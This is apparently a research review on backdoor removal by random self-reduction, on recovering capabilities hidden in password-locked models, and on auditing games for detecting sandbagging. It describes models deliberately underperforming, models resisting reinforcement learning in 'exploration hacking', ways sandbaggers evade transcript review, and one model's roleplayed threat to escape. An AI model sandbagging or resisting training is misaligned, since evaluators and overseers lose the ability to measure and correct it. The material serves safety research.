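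Vafa's classroom example has a similar weakness. To compute 595 + 1431 on a faulty calculator, the user enters (595 + r) + (1431 − r) for several random values of r. This works for occasional bugs, but every pair entered adds up to 2026, so an attacker could corrupt exactly those sums. Computing f(x + r) − f(r) avoids the problem because each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any input.

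If the vote disagrees with M's answer, the defender can be fairly sure that M is wrong on that input. The defender can't be as sure that someone planted the error, because models without backdoors make mistakes too. The backdoor can therefore remain undetectable even though the defender has removed its effect.

### Functions with a few strong patterns

Goldwasser and colleagues' global method applies to functions that take n bits and return 1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which returns 1 if a particular subset of the bits has an even number of ones and −1 if it has an odd number. A function is *Fourier-heavy* if every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least some threshold τ, so that the function combines a few strong parities rather than many weak ones. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their input bits are Fourier-heavy.

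The defender queries the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large weights without checking all 2ⁿ of them. The defender then keeps only the list of parities, discards the model's weights for them, and estimates new weights from trusted examples.

An attacker cannot alter that list without making the model too inaccurate. The squared differences between two functions' weights add up to the average squared difference between their outputs. To hide a parity or add a false one, the attacker would have to shift a weight by more than the accuracy requirement allows. With overwhelming probability, every sufficiently accurate model therefore leads to the same list, and the cleaned model meets the strictest version of the definition.

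For decision trees that test at most log₂ n bits, this takes polynomial time when the inputs are uniformly random. Learning from random examples seems to be much harder, even for a function that depends on only log₂ n of its bits, and theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. However, the theorem covers only very accurate suspect models. For trees that test up to four bits, τ is 1/8, and the model can be wrong on at most one input in 9,216. For trees that test up to ten bits, the limit is about one in 38 million.

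### Linear functions and polynomials

The formula f(x + r) − f(r) does not work for the many models that predict ordinary real numbers, such as prices. Real numbers do not wrap round, so x + r might fall outside the region where the defender has checked the model's accuracy. Even if x + r stays inside, its distribution depends on x, which the attacker may have chosen.

For linear functions, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input x, sampled so that each point alone is uniformly distributed over the region. The defender queries the model at both points and extends the line through the two outputs to x to get a prediction. They repeat this and take the median, so a minority of wildly wrong outputs does no harm. The method uses no trusted examples beyond those for the accuracy check. The number of queries does not grow with the number of variables n, whereas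 learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

The main drawback is that the cleaned answer is less precise than the model. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a random point falls within half a radius of the centre is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If x is at the centre, the two random points are therefore both far from x and at almost the same distance, so a small error in either answer becomes a large one when the defender extends the line. The proof requires the model to be 20n times as precise as the cleaned answer, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables, a cleaned answer accurate to within one unit requires a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs.

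The attacker can still put the answer anywhere within that one unit. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this influence with a second method, which uses trusted examples to measure and subtract the bias the attacker introduced. The cleaned answer is correct on average for every input, and the errors grow in proportion to n⁰·⁹ instead of n. This method also assumes that any noise in the real-world answers is harmless.

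Polynomials work similarly. Along any straight line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in one variable, and d + 1 points determine it. For example, a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables can have 5,151 coefficients, but the defender can calculate its value at x from its values at only three other points on a line through x.

In modular arithmetic with a prime modulus, this correction is exact. Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain in *Backdoors in ML*, their notes on Vafa's lecture, that each vote is correct at least two-thirds of the time if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, which is one in nine when the degree d is 2.

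With real numbers, the loss of precision is much worse than for linear functions. The bound on error growth is roughly (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for the same polynomial, ignoring a constant factor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that large growth is unavoidable if the defender wants the true value and has only the model's answers. One of their examples is a polynomial that equals 1 at the centre of a ball but is close to zero almost everywhere else in it. A model that always returned zero would be accurate for both that polynomial and the constant function zero, so the defender could not tell from its answers whether the correct value at the centre was 1 or 0.

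### Why averaging over nearby inputs is not enough

*Randomised smoothing* requires much less structure. The defender adds random noise to x many times and returns the model's most frequent answer. Suppose this answer appears with probability p when the noise has standard deviation σ. A 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then guarantees that the smoothed model gives the same answer everywhere within a distance

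R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. If p is only 0.6, R falls to about 0.13. More noise can increase the distance, but it also blurs real differences between inputs and makes the smoothed model less accurate.

The theorem guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. An attacker who wants a wrong answer at x can corrupt the model on every input near x. The smoothed model then gives the wrong answer, and R is large because nearly all the noisy copies produce it.

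Corrupting the neighbourhood of one input barely affects the model's overall accuracy, because that neighbourhood is a tiny part of a high-dimensional space. In random self-reduction, by contrast, the defender's queries range over all possible inputs. To control the result, the attacker would have to corrupt a substantial share of those inputs, and the accuracy check would detect that much corruption. Alam and Saalmann list combining the two approaches as an open question.

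### Why no method works for every source of data

A cleaning method that worked for every possible source of inputs and answers would also have to work when the supplier was honest and the suspect model answered every query correctly. In that case, the method would be a way of learning a function by querying it.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that asking questions gives no substantial advantage to a learner that must work on every source of data. In the proof, the learner draws a large random sample of labelled examples and runs the question-asking method as though the sample were the entire source, answering its questions from the sample. A result that is accurate on a large enough sample is also accurate on the original source. A universal cleaning method would therefore be no more efficient than learning from random examples, up to constant factors, and so would fail the efficiency requirement.

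Completely random functions give a simpler example, since they leave the defender nothing from which to reconstruct a corrupted answer.

Feldman's argument does not apply to the methods for linear and Fourier-heavy functions because they assume uniformly random inputs. It also limits only what a defender can do by querying the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a defender who reads the model's weights could do better.

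### The distance to language models

These methods treat the model as a black box, so in principle they work as well on a transformer as on any other program. But they depend on the structure of the correct answers, and nobody has established a suitable structure for open-ended text.

To clean an answer from a language model in the same way, a defender would need to turn the user's prompt into several others, each of which looks like a random ordinary prompt and reveals nothing by itself about the original. The defender would also need a rule for calculating the answer to the original prompt from the answers to the others. For f(x) = 7x mod 101, the rule is subtraction, but there is no obvious equivalent for a request to summarise a contract or debug a program.

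Paraphrasing the prompt might remove a password, but it mostly preserves the prompt's meaning. It therefore has the same weakness as smoothing. An attacker could make the model misbehave on every prompt about a particular company, and a paraphrased prompt would still be about that company. Voting is also difficult when a question has many good answers.

Alam and Saalmann's notes from April 2026 still list two open questions: whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way" and how well cleaning can work in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in June 2025, but nobody appears to have tested the method on a neural network, even for a simple arithmetic task.

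Researchers have made more progress on finding self-reductions automatically. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) introduces Bitween, a program that evaluates a function at related random points, searches for an equation connecting the values, and tries to verify it. On a benchmark of 80 mathematical functions, including several that neural networks use, Bitween found self-reductions for 43 with a fixed set of query types, and for 64 when language-model agents could propose new types.

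One of its discoveries was the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function common in neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

For example, the values of σ(3) and σ(2), about 0.953 and 0.881, are enough to recover σ(1), about 0.731. But a self-reduction for one component does not provide one for a network that combines millions of components. Bitween also starts from functions with known formulas, whereas nobody has a formula for the tasks language models are trained on.

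Other theorists are studying when correcting answers is easier than detecting attacks. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) began this comparison in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, which covers adversarial inputs rather than planted backdoors. In the expanded version, Gluch and colleagues prove that when attackers' and defenders' computing resources differ by a quadratic factor, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender in a class. For tasks with many valid answers, this no longer holds when the gap is smaller. Neither result provides a way to remove a backdoor from a language model.

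A buyer might instead try to prevent the supplier from planting a backdoor. Alam and Saalmann describe schemes in which an honest party supplies the random numbers for training and the supplier gives a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure. This would stop the supplier from editing the weights afterwards or tampering with the randomness, which are two ways to plant a cryptographic backdoor. The supplier could still use poisoned data, and such proofs are not yet efficient enough for large models.

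Developers can already fine-tune language models on trusted examples, but fine-tuning has no guarantee like those of Goldwasser and colleagues, so developers have to judge by experiment whether it has removed a backdoor.

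## Recovering hidden capabilities from password-locked models

Natural failures of elicitation are too rare to study systematically, so Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities in models on purpose. They used these password-locked models to run the first systematic test of how much an auditor can recover by training. Later studies kept the basic design and tried stronger locks, poorer supervision and methods that edit a model's activations.

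### Locking a model

The experimenters take a strong model and a much weaker one. They train the strong model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate the weak model when it doesn't. If x is a problem, p is the password, and S(x) and W(x) are a strong and a weak answer to x, the training data are

D = {(x, W(x))} ∪ {(p + x + p, S(x))}.

The plus signs join pieces of text, so the password comes both before and after the problem. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Many of the problems with weak answers had other text in the same place, so the model had to learn this particular password instead of reacting to any unusual text.

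The trained model still has the strong capability but shows only the weak one without the password. The experimenters then act as an auditor who may train the model but never uses the password. They use the password only to measure the *ceiling*, which is the locked model's performance when given the password. A good elicitation method closes most of the gap between the model's performance without the password and the ceiling.

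There were four main tasks. Each used a locked model with about 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 answers |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 answers |
| Explaining the bug in a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
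| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key |

A fifth, toy task used models small enough to train from scratch. The experimenters used separate problems for locking, elicitation and final testing, so the auditor never trained a model on a problem it had seen during locking. They also taught each weak model to make a proper attempt at its task, because an evaluator can usually get at least a poor attempt out of a model.

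### Training on good demonstrations

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One demonstration was this effective partly because the experimenters trained on it at least 256 times. Each run took about an hour on one GPU.

One program is far too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must have been in the weights already. For cases where nobody knows what the model could do before training, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much information about the task, in bits, the weights gain during training, which may be very little if the capability was already latent.

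Recovering the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that tasks with long answers need fewer because those answers contain more information and are harder to memorise. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits, and a model can memorise a few letters without getting better at the subject.

On the bug-explanation task, a few demonstrations produced most of the improvement, but performance stopped well short of the ceiling, probably because reinforcement learning had made the strong model's explanations better than the reference explanations. When the experimenters trained the locked model on the strong model's own answers instead, which an auditor would not normally have, it came very close to the ceiling.

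The figures may be slightly optimistic. For each number of demonstrations, the experimenters tried several lengths of training and reported the best score on the test problems. An auditor who can't score the answers can't choose the length of training this way.

The result also holds when the password is not a fixed phrase. In one variation, a model solved problems well in English with standard mathematical notation, but badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it, even though it had never seen good answers in that form during locking.

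### Unlocking one subject through another

An evaluator may have good demonstrations only for harmless subjects, or only for easy problems. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and tested them on the rest. In mathematics, training on one branch or one level of difficulty unlocked the others completely. On multiple-choice questions, sorted into broad groups such as science, biology and law, the effect was usually strong but varied between groups. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, training on either one also unlocked the other.

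The experimenters then gave each subject its own password. If a prompt contained the password for the wrong subject, the model had to answer as badly as if there were no password. Training on one subject still unlocked the others about as well as before. These models were less cleanly locked, doing somewhat better than intended without the password and somewhat worse with it. This was particularly true when the subjects were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty.

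One interpretation is that the model still represents correctness in general more prominently than correctness in a single subject such as biology. Training that favours correct answers in one subject would then favour them in every subject.

Locks also spread between subjects. When the experimenters left one subject out of the locking data, the model still performed badly on it. Unlocking that subject took about as many demonstrations as unlocking one they had locked directly, so an auditor could not avoid the lock by starting with a subject missing from the locking data.

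### When the demonstrations are poor

For some dangerous capabilities, the best available demonstrations may be worse than what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an early open model that often made mistakes on these tasks. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but did not reach their full ability, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

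The password-locked models probably did better than their teacher, a result known as *weak-to-strong generalisation*, because it is hard to train a strong model to copy all of a weak model's errors. But an evaluator who saw only the final score could easily mistake that score for the model's best. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tried to elicit dangerous capabilities by training the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

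Training locked models on a few answers from the weak model they already imitated slightly improved their performance on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than what the locked models already produced, so the training must have disturbed the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results, and for multiple choice the experimenters removed it by changing how they trained the lock.

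Other researchers have found locks that break just as easily. The 2026 post *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* reports that it was hard to train models to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, in a way that survived even fine-tuning on pirate-style answers, which are unrelated to the hidden capability. A lock that breaks under such training is too weak to show whether a better elicitation method works.

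Training on a weaker model's answers to the actual task is a harsher test than training on answers to unrelated prompts. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses both methods against models that hold back when asked to find and disclose a vulnerability. It allows 64 training steps on answers to unrelated prompts but only two on a weaker model's answers to the hard test problems, on the grounds that the second method is much stronger. A lock that survives those two steps might still fail with more training of the same kind.

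### When the auditor can only score answers

The auditor can use reinforcement learning if nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one. Greenblatt and colleagues had the most success with two simple methods.

In *expert iteration*, the model writes one answer to each of 640 problems. The auditor scores the answers, keeps the best 64 and trains the model on them. The auditor repeats this with the improved model and another 640 problems, for up to 50 rounds. The other method is a repeated form of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The model writes two answers to each problem, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely. The auditor discards pairs with equal scores.

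Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanation. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked models imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at it. A model that gets one answer in ten right produces about 64 correct answers in a round of expert iteration, enough to fill the training set. At one in 10,000, about 94% of rounds contain no correct answers, and the auditor then trains the model on 64 wrong answers picked at random.

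In the most extreme case, the locked model produced random text unless it had the password. Reinforcement learning failed because the model produced no good answers to reinforce. Training on a few good demonstrations still unlocked the model with only slightly more data than usual, but this method requires an auditor who can supply those demonstrations.

Mediocre demonstrations can make reinforcement learning more useful. Training a locked model briefly on answers from a model of intermediate quality made it succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. The combination often reached high performance in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. It worked best when training on the demonstrations ended before performance seemed to have peaked.

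### Models that avoid good answers during training

The locked models in these experiments gave bad answers because they imitated a weak model, which sometimes succeeded by luck. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied models that deliberately avoid the answers a developer wants to reinforce. Its experiments used versions of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers.

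Jang and colleagues tried to elicit the models' abilities with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing, so a model can block this kind of training by failing consistently.

One model wrote worse code when the task contained a sign that it was part of a safety evaluation, passing about 20% of the test cases instead of about 65%. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the lost performance in a weakly locked version but hardly any in a strongly locked one. On a different coding benchmark, a model that had only been told to do badly returned to normal within 100 training steps, whereas a model trained to do badly stayed well below that level for over 500.

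Another model had a search tool for answering questions about hazardous biology. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose on ordinary questions but fell on questions marked as an evaluation, even though the auditor rewarded correct answers to both. The model would have seemed unable to learn the task if an evaluator had looked only at the marked questions.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations quickly removed this resistance. Ten steps raised the biology model's accuracy on marked questions from 80% to 98%, and the strongly locked coding model recovered fully after about 100 steps. The coding demonstrations came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, and the researchers kept only the high-scoring ones. This suggests that an auditor who can score answers could use a weaker model to find good ones and train the suspect model on them. This won't work for tasks that only the suspect model can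 do.

Jang and colleagues also found that resistance was harder to maintain when the reward gave partial credit. Programs that fail can still pass different numbers of tests, so reinforcement learning can reward the better ones, whereas wrong answers to a multiple-choice question all score zero. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, finer-grained rewards sped up training somewhat but made little difference to the overall results, perhaps because their models were not resisting training.

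The resistance may be weaker than it appears in these results. All the elicitation runs used the same implementation of GRPO on one family of models, and the researchers say that longer training or another algorithm might have recovered more. They also had to train the models to resist. Existing commercial models rarely failed on purpose to avoid being retrained when they were given only minimal information about their training. Some did this much more often when the prompt explained the situation and supplied a strategy, and the accuracy of Gemini 3.0 Pro fell by up to about 58 percentage points. Those tests involved no actual training, so they show that a model can form such a plan but not that it could carry it out.

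### Models locked from the start

Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with transformers of 18 million parameters, which they could train from scratch. Each problem consisted of four numbers and a sequence of functions to apply to them, drawn from a set of 32. The model had to apply every function correctly when given the password, but without it had to treat 16 of the 32 as if they left the numbers unchanged.

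Some models learned the functions first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same degree. Among the models locked afterwards, those that had seen more locking data were harder to unlock. But all the models eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations. It is unknown whether the same ratio would hold for a language model locked throughout pretraining, since a toy model has few other skills for the hidden one to overlap with.

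### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025). They hid capabilities in several models, including two versions of Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, and tried to recover them by prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. The tasks were programming and multiple-choice questions, including some from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

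Some of the models also had a stronger lock called *circuit-breaking*, extra training that disrupts the model's internal activations whenever the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in the original comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden capabilities but steering could not. Only fine-tuning worked on programming. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

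Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later retested the released models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They obtained the multiple-choice accuracies below, in per cent. In a *prefill*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. Guessing would score about 25%.

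| Method | Ordinary lock, base model | Ordinary lock, chat model | Stronger lock, base model | Stronger lock, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

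Prompting did much better than standard fine-tuning against the ordinary lock. Against the stronger lock, five worked examples did little to unlock either the base or the chat model. Prefill and fine-tuning both worked on the base model, but neither worked well on the chat model.

The last row shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. They record which attention heads tend to vary together when a model answers honestly and when it underperforms, then adjust only the heads that lose the most connections within their usual group. For the password-locked models, they did this without the password. Training so few parameters also made the results more consistent. Over five trials on the ordinary base model, the standard deviation was about 1 percentage point, compared with 17 for fine-tuning all the weights.

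The poor results for ordinary fine-tuning seem to contradict those of Le and colleagues, who trained ordinary locks into eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on all eleven. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than it had with the password.)

The number of demonstrations may explain much of the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple choice, while Niyigaba and colleagues used only sixteen for fine-tuning in one of their other comparisons. The locks also differed. Le and colleagues trained theirs on only 160 to 240 questions, and in the toy task, locks trained on less data were easier to undo. A finding that fine-tuning works therefore applies only to the lock and the amount of data tested. If an auditor fine-tunes on a few dozen multiple-choice answers and sees no improvement,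 that is little evidence that the model has no hidden capability.

### Setting the lock from inside

Le and colleagues also revisited the finding that steering fails. They ran their locked models with and without the password, recorded the activations, and took the average difference between the two at a given layer. This gives a direction v in the space of activations. For an activation h, the number hᵀv measures how far h lies along that direction. Their method, *reference-grafting*, replaces this number with the value t\* that it usually has when the model answers honestly:

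h → h − (hᵀv)v + t\*v.

The middle term removes the activation's current value along v, and the last term adds the new value. Components orthogonal to v stay the same. Ordinary steering instead adds a fixed amount, so the result depends on the activation's original value.

The difference matters because the lock behaves like a switch. In a small Qwen model, the value was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the experimenters raised it, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way between the two, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero, another common form of steering, falls short of this threshold and recovered only about a third of the gap, while grafting at five layers recovered 98%.

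Across the eleven models, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. On the released models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% for the chat version of Mistral-7B and 94% for the base version, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also worked on three programming models that Le and colleagues had themselves locked, but much less well on a general-purpose model.

However, grafting breaks the rule that Greenblatt and colleagues set for the auditor, because the honest value comes from running the model with the password. Two to five such runs were enough, and they could be on a different subject. Grafting recovered about 90% of the gap on hazardous knowledge with recordings from school science questions, but only about 28% without using the password. An auditor also can't take the direction from a model that underperforms for another reason. A direction taken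 from a model that was told to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from a password-locked one.

Grafting is therefore better evidence about how the locks work than about what an outside auditor could achieve. To use it, the auditor would need some examples of the model behaving honestly, and those are hard to get from a model that always hides its ability during an audit.

Grafting did not work against circuit-breaking. When Le and colleagues rebuilt this stronger lock on one of their own models, grafting made performance slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. Yet the model did almost as well as the original when given the password, and removing the added circuit-breaking weights restored the ordinary lock. Le and colleagues conclude that the capability is "gated, not destroyed". They could remove those weights because they had added them as a separate component,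 but an auditor with only the finished model might not have that component separately.

In the released model with the stronger lock, grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when the experimenters looked only at which answer letter the model rated most likely. When they let the model write freely and counted only coherent text, it recovered 35%. The letter-based score is convenient but can mislead, because the model could often pick the right letter but could not use the knowledge to write a sensible answer. The 35% figure is more relevant to a risk that depends on someone following the model's written instructions.

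### Why these locks are not cryptographic

The auditors in these experiments trained the model to give good answers without the password, which they never looked for or discovered. The cryptographic argument for unelicitability requires that the behaviour cannot be reached without the trigger, which is not true of a password-locked model.

The strong capability stays in weights that the model also uses for its weaker answers. Locking creates no pressure to remove the knowledge behind the good answers, because the model needs it whenever the password appears. Further training therefore only has to make good answers the default.

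The experiments with several passwords show this most clearly. With real cryptographic keys, learning to open one lock would not help open another with an independent key. In the locked models, training on one subject unlocked the others because a preference for good answers could spread between subjects, whatever their passwords. The switch that Le and colleagues found is consistent with this. They could use the direction from one subject to unlock another, so it seems to represent whether the model is holding back rather than what it knows.

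Fine-tuning would probably still elicit the hidden capabilities if a one-way check replaced the learned password test, however long the password was, because fine-tuning does not involve guessing the password. This is an inference from how the auditors succeeded, as none of these experiments included such a check.

A lock can be hard to open without being cryptographic. The rebuilt circuit-breaking lock resisted all the methods that Le and colleagues tried, but there is no proof that it would resist others. They mention earlier work in which stronger attacks, optimised separately for each input, got past circuit-breaking that was meant to prevent jailbreaks. An auditor can name the mathematical problem that someone would have to solve to open a cryptographic lock, but can judge the strength of a trained lock only by which methods have failed to open it so far.

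### How password-locked models differ from real cases

Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which a capability hidden by accident, or by a model acting for its own reasons, might differ from one behind a password:

- The internal mechanism may be different. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas a real model might hide a capability in response to many features of its situation. Le and colleagues found a similar switch in models that had learned through reinforcement learning to fail evaluations, with no fixed password. But when the models wrote longer answers, the suppression was spread over the whole text, and grafting failed in three of four usable trials.
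- A real model might not try enough different answers for reinforcement learning to find a good one. Greenblatt and colleagues had taught their weak models to imitate strong answers, which left some signal to build on. Jang and colleagues' later results show that this was a serious limitation.
- The hidden capability may be less prominent in a real model. The experimenters had trained their models to do the task especially well when the password was present, which may have made good answers easy to bring back. An ability that the model picked up in passing during pretraining might need many more demonstrations.

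The last difference makes the experiments more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about accidental failures of elicitation. A model that is deliberately underperforming could presumably produce the good answer readily, which may not be true of a model whose evaluator has not found the right prompt.

Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, and they consider the models a poor test of methods that rely on prompting. They did not model a developer who tries to deceive an auditor and might use techniques designed to make fine-tuning fail.

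## Telling a model that hides its ability from one that lacks it

The experimenters who locked capabilities behind passwords knew they were there. An auditor who sees a model solve 30% of a set of hacking exercises usually doesn't know whether it has hidden capabilities. Elicitation can raise the score, perhaps to the best the model can do. *Detection* means working out whether the model was holding back when it scored 30%.

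Elicitation fails only if a model still performs below its ability, so it does no harm if the auditor's methods also improve a model that was hiding nothing. A detection method, however, must catch models that sandbag without flagging those that don't, which is hard if sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbags, and a test flags 90% of sandbagging models and 10% of the rest, about 92% of the models it flags are not sandbagging.

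Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested both tasks in a contest between two teams (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). They argue that detection is worth pursuing even where elicitation works, because developers need evidence of whether models are sandbagging and need to check that elicitation has succeeded.

### The rules of the game

A team of three or four builders prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and chose the tasks for testing them. An auditing team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, without knowing how the builders had made the models. A referee enforced the rules and judged the auditors' evidence.

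The tasks were BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), BigCodeBench (programming), GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions), tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and Intercode CTF. Intercode CTF tests skills relevant to hacking by having the model use software tools to find hidden text in a computer system.

The auditors had the weights, the transcripts and every system prompt. For comparison, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model they knew was not sandbagging. They were not allowed to compare the five models with one another or try to identify the public models the builders had started from. These rules put them in the position of an auditor with a single untrusted model.

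In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models or compute gradients. In the second, they had another 80 and could train on up to 16 correct demonstrations of a task, which came from a stronger model, Claude Opus. Nobody told them between the phases how they had done. To win, they had to:

- give every sandbagging model an overall probability of sandbagging of at least 90%
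- give every other model a probability of at most 50%
- support each accusation with evidence that the referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

The builders had to prove that each sandbagging model was hiding ability by showing that it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with a password than without one. The other models, which Taylor and colleagues call benign, could not score more than five points below the models the builders started from.

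The limit on benign models was necessary because nobody can reliably show that a model has lost an ability. Training two of the benign models to behave oddly lowered their scores on Intercode CTF by about 11 points. The builders did not intend to hide anything, but they could not rule out that the models had learned to underperform only under certain conditions, so they left those results out of the game. This made the game easier to judge, but it also removed the case that an evaluator would find hardest, a model whose training has damaged an ability instead of hiding it.

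### What the auditors concluded

The table gives the auditors' overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the builders had made | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on Intercode CTF | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
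| Yew | Benign, much weaker than its size suggests | 95% | 95% |

Cedar and Oak are both versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The benign models came from three other public models.

In the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the model that sandbagged most widely. In the second phase, they were right about Cedar and Maple but reversed their correct judgment of Oak. An auditor who called all five models benign would have been right about three.

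Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence because the rules required at least 90% for an accusation. The rules probably also explain the two figures of 49%, which are just below the limit for a benign model.

### Reading the answers

The auditors read transcripts themselves and used AI agents to search for deliberate mistakes. This had worked fairly well in a 40-hour trial game with five other models. One of the two sandbagging models in the trial had learned from the answers of a model told to underperform. The sandbagging model's programs contained errors that looked intentional, such as dropping the last row of a table or rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The auditors gave it a 91% probability of sandbagging. They gave only 49% to the other, which had learned from the genuine errors of weaker models, and no more than 30% to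 any of the three unmodified, benign models.

For the final game, the builders trained both sandbagging models to imitate a real weaker model. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Their search tool had caught 84% of cases when they tested it on models instructed to sandbag, but that figure couldn't be used to predict how well it would work on models whose mistakes were ordinary.

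Models that were hiding nothing also showed plenty of suspicious behaviour. An AI agent decided that one of these models, Baobab, was sandbagging on the science questions, partly because its accuracy was 49.9%. The agent thought a score so close to 50% might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

The builders made Yew from the auditors' own trusted reference model by inserting 300 layers that passed their input on unchanged. Yew had 73 billion parameters but the abilities of a model with 8 billion. The auditors expected more from a model that size, so when it repeated commands that had already failed, they took this as a sign of sandbagging. They could have noticed that its answers were nearly identical to the reference model's, but a sandbagging model that imitated the reference model would also have given similar answers.

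Reading transcripts can still reveal unexpected behaviour. In one of 3,200 games of tic-tac-toe, Maple spoke as a melodramatic character called Stein who threatened to escape from a "virtual dungeon" and hunt down his captor. The builders had not known about this behaviour, and Taylor and colleagues concede that Maple may not deserve the label "benign".

### Changing the prompt

In the first phase, the auditors based most of their conclusions on rewriting the system prompt and looking for surprising improvements. They tried 16 prompts, including psalms, false administrator overrides, instructions to reason like the physicist Richard Feynman, and instructions to do badly. They reasoned that a psalm should not make an ordinary model better at programming, so an improvement would suggest that the model had been hiding its ability.

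But benign models often improved too, sometimes with irrelevant prompts, and different prompts helped different models. Cedar improved less than Yew or the reference model. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in how much prompting helped between tasks on which models were sandbagging and tasks on which they were not.

Chance alone would have produced some of the improvements. The auditors had to judge 16 prompts on each of 21 combinations of model and task, for a total of 336 comparisons. If no prompt had any effect, about 17 of these would still pass a significance test at the 5% level.

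The method did contribute to one correct judgement. Oak improved by eight points on Intercode CTF, and the auditors gave a 75% probability that it was sandbagging there. But they also gave a 92% probability that it was sandbagging on BIG-Bench Hard, which was wrong.

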